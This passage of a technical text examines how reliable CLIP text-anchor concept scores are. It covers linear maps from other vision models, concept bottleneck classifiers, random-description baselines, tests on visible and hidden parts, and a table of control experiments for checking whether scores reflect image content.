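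The paper also checks whether the highest-ranked concepts affect the prediction. Removing the top ten changed 16.9 percent of predictions, compared with 1.4 percent for ten random concepts. This confirms that the ranking finds the largest terms in the sum. It does not test whether the names are correct, because shuffling the names among the concepts would leave both percentages unchanged. The Waterbirds experiment does test the names, because it used them to choose which directions to remove.

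Accuracy doesn't show that the names are right either. Training only to match CLIP's probabilities gave the same combined accuracy as CLIP, 0.693. The version that also kept the vectors near their phrases reached 0.682, yet its explanations were more relevant to the images. The explanations may also describe a different prediction from CLIP's, since the method and CLIP chose the same category for 92.9 percent of images with 100 ImageNet categories but only 72.4 percent with all 1,000.

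### Reading other vision models through a linear map

Text2Concept extends text anchors to vision models that have no text encoder. Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet's training images through such a model and through CLIP, then train a linear layer to predict CLIP's image vector $x$ from the other model's features $h$. For a new image, the layer gives $\hat x=Wh+b$, and the tool computes the plain cosine between $\hat x$ and a text anchor.

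A good fit does not guarantee accurate angles. For any anchor $t$ of length 1, the error in the inner product satisfies

$$|\hat x\cdot t-x\cdot t|\le\|\hat x-x\|.$$

This bound is too loose to be very useful. CLIP's normalized image vectors have a total variance of about 0.53. If the layer captured 80 percent of that variance, the typical distance between $\hat x$ and $x$ would be about 0.33, so a score could be off by that much. If the error pointed in a random direction among 512 dimensions, it would typically change a score by about 0.014, which is still nearly as large as the 0.017 gap between "snake" and "turtle" in OpenAI's example.

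If the layer minimizes squared error, the mapped score before normalization, $\hat x\cdot t$, is the best linear prediction, over the training images, of the score that CLIP would give the image. It does not directly measure what the other model represents. For example, a model might recognize fire engines but have no information about colour. The layer can still learn that CLIP gives fire engines high scores for "red", and their mapped vectors will then score high for "red" too. Testing the model on a fire engine repainted blue would reveal the mistake, because the mapped score for "red" would not fall.

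### Classifying from concept scores

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a list of concepts, then predicts the category from those scores alone. Early versions needed images labelled for every concept, and CLIP's text anchors removed that cost. Of 29 systems that Kazmierczak and colleagues list, 28 use CLIP. The second step is usually a linear layer:

$$y_c=b_c+\sum_j W_{cj}\,s_j,$$

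where $s_j$ is the image's score for concept $j$ and $y_c$ is the result for category $c$.

Training this layer can hide errors in the scores. An anchor offset adds a constant to $s_j$, and the layer can cancel it by adjusting $b_c$. An input offset adds the same amount to all of an image's scores, which doesn't change the chosen category if the weights $W_{cj}$ sum to the same value for every category.

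If the list contains 512 linearly independent anchors, their scores contain all the information in a 512-number embedding, so any linear classifier on the embedding can be rewritten as a linear classifier on the scores. Random phrases would therefore allow the same accuracy as meaningful concept names, unless the training limits how many concepts each category may use.

Moayeri and colleagues used only 28 attributes, so this argument doesn't fully apply to their model. Its attribute scores were far less accurate than human attribute labels, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.8, but it still reached 93.8 percent accuracy on ten categories, compared with 94.5 percent for a classifier that used the human labels.

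Random text can also replace descriptions in zero-shot classification. A common technique asks a language model to describe each category, then averages the embeddings of prompts such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and got comparable improvements on many datasets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging several variations of the category name, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the descriptions contributed information. A reply, *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), used an evaluation designed to exclude this averaging effect and found that descriptions can help if they are chosen to distinguish a category from its closest competitors.

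### Concepts that accompany what is shown

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the scores themselves in their experiment on visible and hidden parts. Each test paired a category that normally has the part with one that lacks it, such as tiger cats with gondolas for "tail" or Model T cars with turnstiles for "wheel". They drew random samples ten times for each combination.

Buildings gave the same result as birds and objects. With cosines multiplied by 100, the averages were 18.16 for buildings with the architectural feature, 18.09 for buildings of the same style without it, and 16.71 for buildings of another style. For telling images with the part from images of the same category without it, the area under the ROC curve was 0.550 for buildings, 0.495 for objects and 0.485 for birds, where 0.5 is chance.

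The bird result is the least certain. An automatic detector decided which photographs showed each part, and the parts included "brown or grayish body" and "white belly". Almost any photograph of a whip-poor-will shows the bird's body, so some of the "absent" labels may be detector failures. The results for objects and buildings come from datasets annotated for parts. Kazmierczak and colleagues also warn that the images without the part included more close-ups, which may have raised those images' scores.

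The CHILI method is meant to separate the evidence for a part from the evidence for its surroundings. It splits a score into contributions from attention heads and image patches, and gives more weight to heads whose activity overlaps with the outline of the concept. The areas under the curve rose to 0.587 for buildings, 0.596 for objects and 0.533 for birds, but these are still close to chance. Using these scores in concept bottleneck models changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is more evidence that classification accuracy is a poor measure of whether concept scores track visible parts.

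The close-ups would be an error of geometry if they raise an image's scores for every phrase. A high score for "tail" because tails usually accompany cats is an error of content, which belongs to the specific part of the score. To tell the two apart, take two images and two anchors and compute

$$D=s(x_1,t_1)-s(x_1,t_2)-s(x_2,t_1)+s(x_2,t_2).$$

Any term in $D$ that depends only on the image or only on the anchor appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Suppose $x_1$ shows a cat with its tail visible, $x_2$ shows a cat with its tail hidden, and ears are visible in both. Let $t_1$ be "tail" and $t_2$ be "ear". If $D$ averages zero over many such pairs, subtracting offsets can't make the score detect tails. Whitening can change $D$ by weighting directions differently, but it can't add information that the embeddings lack.

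The same calculation applies to word order. If the anchors are "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree", and the two images show one scene each, then $D$ is zero when the text encoder gives both captions the same vector. A model that passes either of Winoground's two comparisons must have $D>0$, because that is the sum of the comparison's two inequalities. Removing offsets can therefore turn a failed example into a pass only if $D$ was already positive. A weighted list of concepts also can't represent word order, since "tree", "in" and "shopping cart" have the same sum in any order.

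Whether a score counts as an error also depends on the claim it is used to support. Ozdemir and colleagues found "a hammock" among the top concepts for a picture of the sea that showed no hammock. The score may correctly reflect that hammocks and the sea appear together in captions, but it would be wrong to report that the picture contains a hammock.

### Control experiments

Several controls help to identify the source of a result. Each changes one thing and repeats the analysis.

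| Control | If the result persists | If the result disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random anchors | The chosen concepts add nothing | The chosen anchors matter, though perhaps only through association |
| Paraphrases | The exact wording is not the cause | The wording or its offset produced the result |
| Shuffled pairings | Offsets are enough to produce it | It depends on which image goes with which anchor |
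| Concept edited out of the image | The score follows the surroundings | The score responds to the concept or to traces of the edit |
| Another encoder | It is not peculiar to one model | It belongs to one model |
| Another reference set | The choice of reference set is not the cause | The correction or the choice of probe images produced it |

Random anchors should resemble the real ones in everything except meaning. Vectors of random numbers lie outside the text cloud, so almost any real phrase will behave differently from them. Phrases of the same length and form, with similar average scores, are a stricter comparison. If a tool outputs names, the user can also shuffle the names and repeat any test that depends on them.

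If each image and each anchor appears once, shuffling the pairings has an exact interpretation. The average score of the real pairs minus the average over all possible pairs equals the average specific part of the real pairs. In the table of nine invented scores, the correct pairs are the dog photo with "dog", the car photo with "car" and the beach photo with "snapshot". They average 0.257, and the whole table averages 0.230. The difference of 0.027 is the average of their specific parts, which are 0.04, 0.04 and 0. Offsets can't explain a positive difference, but the specific parts may still reflect associations.

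Editing an image is the most direct way to test whether a score depends on what the image shows, but the test needs a comparison edit. Suppose a photograph of a dog with a stick scores 0.240 for "a stick". The score falls to 0.220 when the user removes the stick, and to 0.235 when the user instead removes a stone of similar size. About 0.015 of the 0.020 fall comes from the stick rather than from the editing. It also helps to compare the scores for an unrelated phrase before and after the edit, because an edit that makes the picture look less natural may lower every score.

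Paraphrasing the prompt or trying a second encoder is a weaker test of content, since either may repeat the original error. "A stick" and "a wooden branch" both appear with dogs in captions, and two CLIP models trained on similar web data may have learned the same association. Agreement across phrases or models mainly rules out causes specific to one phrase or one model, such as the gibberish hubs that Deguchi and colleagues found separately for each model. An object detector trained on outlined objects is a more independent check, although it can also miss small or hidden objects.

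These controls could be applied to a finding by Bhalla and colleagues, whose tool linked ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers". They checked by hand and found purple flowers in nearly half of the butterfly pictures they examined. This confirms that the pattern exists in the dataset, but not that the concept's weight in a given picture comes from visible flowers. One could compare the weights for butterflies with and without purple flowers, then edit the flowers out of some of the pictures. If the weights stayed the same, they would reflect what usually surrounds a monarch butterfly.
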